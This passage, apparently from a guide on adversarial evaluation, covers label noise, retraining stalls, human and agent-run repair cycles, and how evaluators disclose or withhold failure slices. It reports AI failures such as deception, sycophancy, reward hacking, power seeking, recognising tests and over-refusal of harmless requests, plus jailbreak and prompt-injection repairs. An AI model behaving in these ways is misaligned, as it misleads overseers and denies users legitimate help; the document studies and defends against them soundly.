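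Wrong or ambiguous labels make this worse because a search for errors also collects the examples that carry them. In a constructed example, 400 of 10,000 yes-or-no questions have answer keys chosen at random, and a model gets 1% of the other 9,600 wrong. It disagrees with the key on about 200 of the random questions and 96 of the others, so about two-thirds of its apparent failures come from the 4% of questions with random keys. Shirali and colleagues prove that when the share of random labels exceeds $\varepsilon$, examples with random labels can come to make up a substantial part of the training data. Evaluators should check the labels of discovered failures before handing them over for training.

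In simulations on image classification and sentence comparison, the error also levelled off above zero, although zero was possible. Runs that started badly tended to stay bad. Another design repeats the three-round process three times and combines the results in a second vote. This lowers the guaranteed error to the order of $\varepsilon^3$, but it requires nine rounds of collecting failures, which may be more than most organisers can manage.

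### Why a cycle can both converge and stall

The bounty bound limits how many verified improvements a system can absorb, but it doesn't guarantee that anybody will find them. The stall theorem concerns how imperfect retraining handles failures that people have already found.

They also assume different kinds of repair. A bounty patch stays in the system as a separate component, and the organiser checks that later patches haven't undone it. Retraining doesn't ensure that earlier fixes last, since a new model may get cases wrong that the previous one got right. Shirali and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the model grows more complex each round, much as a bounty system does. In theory it can reach zero error, but they expect it to be too slow or to need too much computation.

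The two results can describe the same system. If $\varepsilon$ is 5% in the dynamic benchmark, errors may remain in about 0.03% of cases. No patch could then reduce the error by 0.5 points, so the system has stalled by one standard and converged by the other. This may be acceptable if the errors are scattered, but if they are all in one small slice, the model never works for the people in that slice.

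A developer who retrains one language model on each new batch of failures can't rely on the bounty guarantee. The evaluator can recover some of the guarantee's benefit by keeping a test for every slice the developer has repaired and rerunning all the tests on each new version. These tests show when a repair has stopped working, but restoring it may take further training, which could damage something else.

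### Twenty rounds with human writers

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested a long cycle in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Workers wrote sentences about ten passages, and a language model classified whether the passage implied each sentence. Some workers saw no model, some earned a bonus for fooling a fixed model, and some earned a bonus for fooling a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each method produced 550 sentences a round for 20 rounds.

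For the first four rounds, training on ordinary sentences, written without a model, gave the best results. By the end, training on sentences written to fool the changing model led to 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary ones, on a test that experts had written without trying to fool any model. The adversarial sentences cost about twice as much each, but buying more ordinary sentences would not have closed the gap, because accuracy with them levelled off early. The best accuracy on that test was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people.

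This is consistent with the stall theorem, under which later rounds can help but are not guaranteed to. Improvement continued well past the third round, though Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 because accuracy on their validation data had begun to level off. More worrying for an evaluator, the twenty rounds improved performance on the ten passages, but the models did no better than the starting model on two outside tests with other passages. The company that fitted its slice had a similar result.

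That experiment used RoBERTa, which is far smaller than current language models. ALBERT, a newer model, also learned most from the adversarial data, but the advantage over ordinary data was smaller (85.8% against 83.1%).

### Automating the repairs

In more recent work on language models, AI agents run the rounds. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour. The agent proposes other kinds of request that might cause the same failure, tests them, and uses the results to propose more. After ten rounds it has about 50 to 60 kinds, each with 20 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones that resemble them. It then trains the model, trying different mixtures of these requests and ordinary training data.

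The agent sets aside about a tenth of the kinds as a final test, choosing ones that differ from those used in training. After it repaired sycophancy in a small open model, the model failed on 5.3% of the harmful requests in this test and was overly defensive on 1.1% of the harmless ones. On an outside sycophancy test, the failure rate fell from 68% to 42%, a far less complete repair than the agent's own test suggests. The tests differ in difficulty, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason to keep back some slices found by a different search.

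Repairs can also damage a model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues had tuned settings by hand for one model, but on a second model the same settings cut accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this drop by using 85% ordinary data, but then reduced sycophancy only slightly.

Chen and colleagues, whose AI agents appeared earlier in the test of carry-over to an unseen benchmark, attempted a wider range of repairs. The ten failures were:

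- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty
- jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing) and privacy violations
- power seeking, social bias and reward hacking

The agents fixed one failure at a time in open models with two to seven billion parameters. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the methods human researchers proposed closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because only they could revise their methods after seeing scores.

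The evidence on side effects is weaker than the evidence on the repairs. Anthropic's summary says that the repairs did not degrade capabilities. The paper tested knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop. Instruction-following fell after all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed because the tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop after all ten repairs suggests that they do weaken instruction-following.

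The held-out benchmarks don't fill this gap. Chen and colleagues chose each one to measure the same failure in a new setting, and their longer audits also looked for the targeted failure. A repair for sycophancy could have made deception worse without failing any of these checks. In some of the jailbreak runs, a check for refusals of harmless requests was useful because several of the highest-scoring methods failed it. One model answered only 6% of harmless requests, below the required minimum of 58%.

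Because fixing one failure can worsen another, a later experiment addressed all ten together. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and discarded any attempt that significantly worsened one of the ten failures. It also discarded attempts that made the model refuse more harmless requests or recognise tests more often. In about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This method protects better against fixing one of the ten failures at the expense of another, but the experiment provides no evidence about failures it did not measure.

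More optimisation also seems to stop helping quickly. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points on their leaderboards, rating bad behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

| Failure | Near the bottom | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 7.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The top-ranked methods had higher benchmark scores than the mid-ranked ones, but their audit results differed little. The researchers treat this as an open question because they tested only four methods per failure. Evaluators should still be cautious about treating further gains on published slices as further progress.

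Chen and colleagues originally called the paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but later dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The narrower claim fits the evidence, because an agent can only optimise against failures that somebody can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. If similar AI systems find the failures, repair them and grade the repairs, they may all miss the same problems.

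### What to give the developer

An evaluator who has confirmed a slice can disclose it in several forms.

| What the developer gets | What it makes possible | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict, such as "fails the African-language requirement" | General work on the requirement | The developer may never find the failure |
| A description, such as "questions that mix Swahili and English" | Collecting or writing suitable data | The slice is now published |
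| Examples of wrong answers | Reproducing the failure and checking the answer key | The developer may fix only cases like the examples, and the evaluator can't reuse them |
| A patch, meaning a rule and a better model | An immediate, tested improvement | The evaluator has helped to build what it is judging |

A description with a few examples is usually the best choice. The examples let the developer confirm the failure, and the description discourages fitting only those examples. Examples alone also hide the definition less well than they seem to, since the A3 agent could generalise from one. A verdict alone makes sense when the evaluator wants to test whether the developer can fix a broad problem without being told where to look, but repeated verdicts can still reveal the slice.

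Patches suit a bounty programme better than an independent evaluation. If an evaluator writes a patch, somebody else should test the result. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest software that turns a participant's examples into a rule that identifies a group, then trains a better model for that group, so that Swahili speakers could take part without knowing machine learning.

### Keeping some discoveries back

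If the evaluator hands over every discovered slice, it has nothing left from that search to test the repair with. It can avoid this as follows:

1. Send the developer any failure that could cause serious harm straight away, and leave it out of the comparison below.
2. Sort the remaining slices by their suspected cause, such as mixed languages or unusual spelling.
3. Test the old model on fresh cases from every slice, since the scores from the search would make any repair look better than it was.
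4. Within each cause, choose by lottery which slices to hand over and which to keep back.
5. After the repair, run the old and new models on both sets, on slices from a separate search, and on harmless cases that resemble the failures.

The lottery makes the withheld slices a control group. A general improvement, such as a larger model, should help both sets about equally. The extra gain on the slices the developer received therefore shows how much of the repair depended on knowing them. If a cause has only one slice, the evaluator can divide that slice into narrower ones before the draw.

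In a constructed example, a search confirms 18 slices. The evaluator hands over 12 for training, and their failure rates fall by 30 points on average. Failure rates on the six withheld slices fall by 30, 28, 25, 5, 2 and 0 points, an average of 15. About half of the gain seems to carry over to the withheld slices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 30 points. The uncertainty comes from the differences between slices, so more questions per slice would not reduce it much. With 20 withheld slices and a similar spread, the interval would be about 8 to 22 points.

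The individual results may be more useful than the average. If the three slices that improved all involve mixed languages and the other three involve unusual spelling, the developer has probably fixed one cause and missed the other. The evaluator can then hand over the spelling slices with that explanation.

Users keep running into the failures while the evaluator withholds them, so before the repair begins, the evaluator should set a date for disclosing them. Withholding them for one round is usually long enough.
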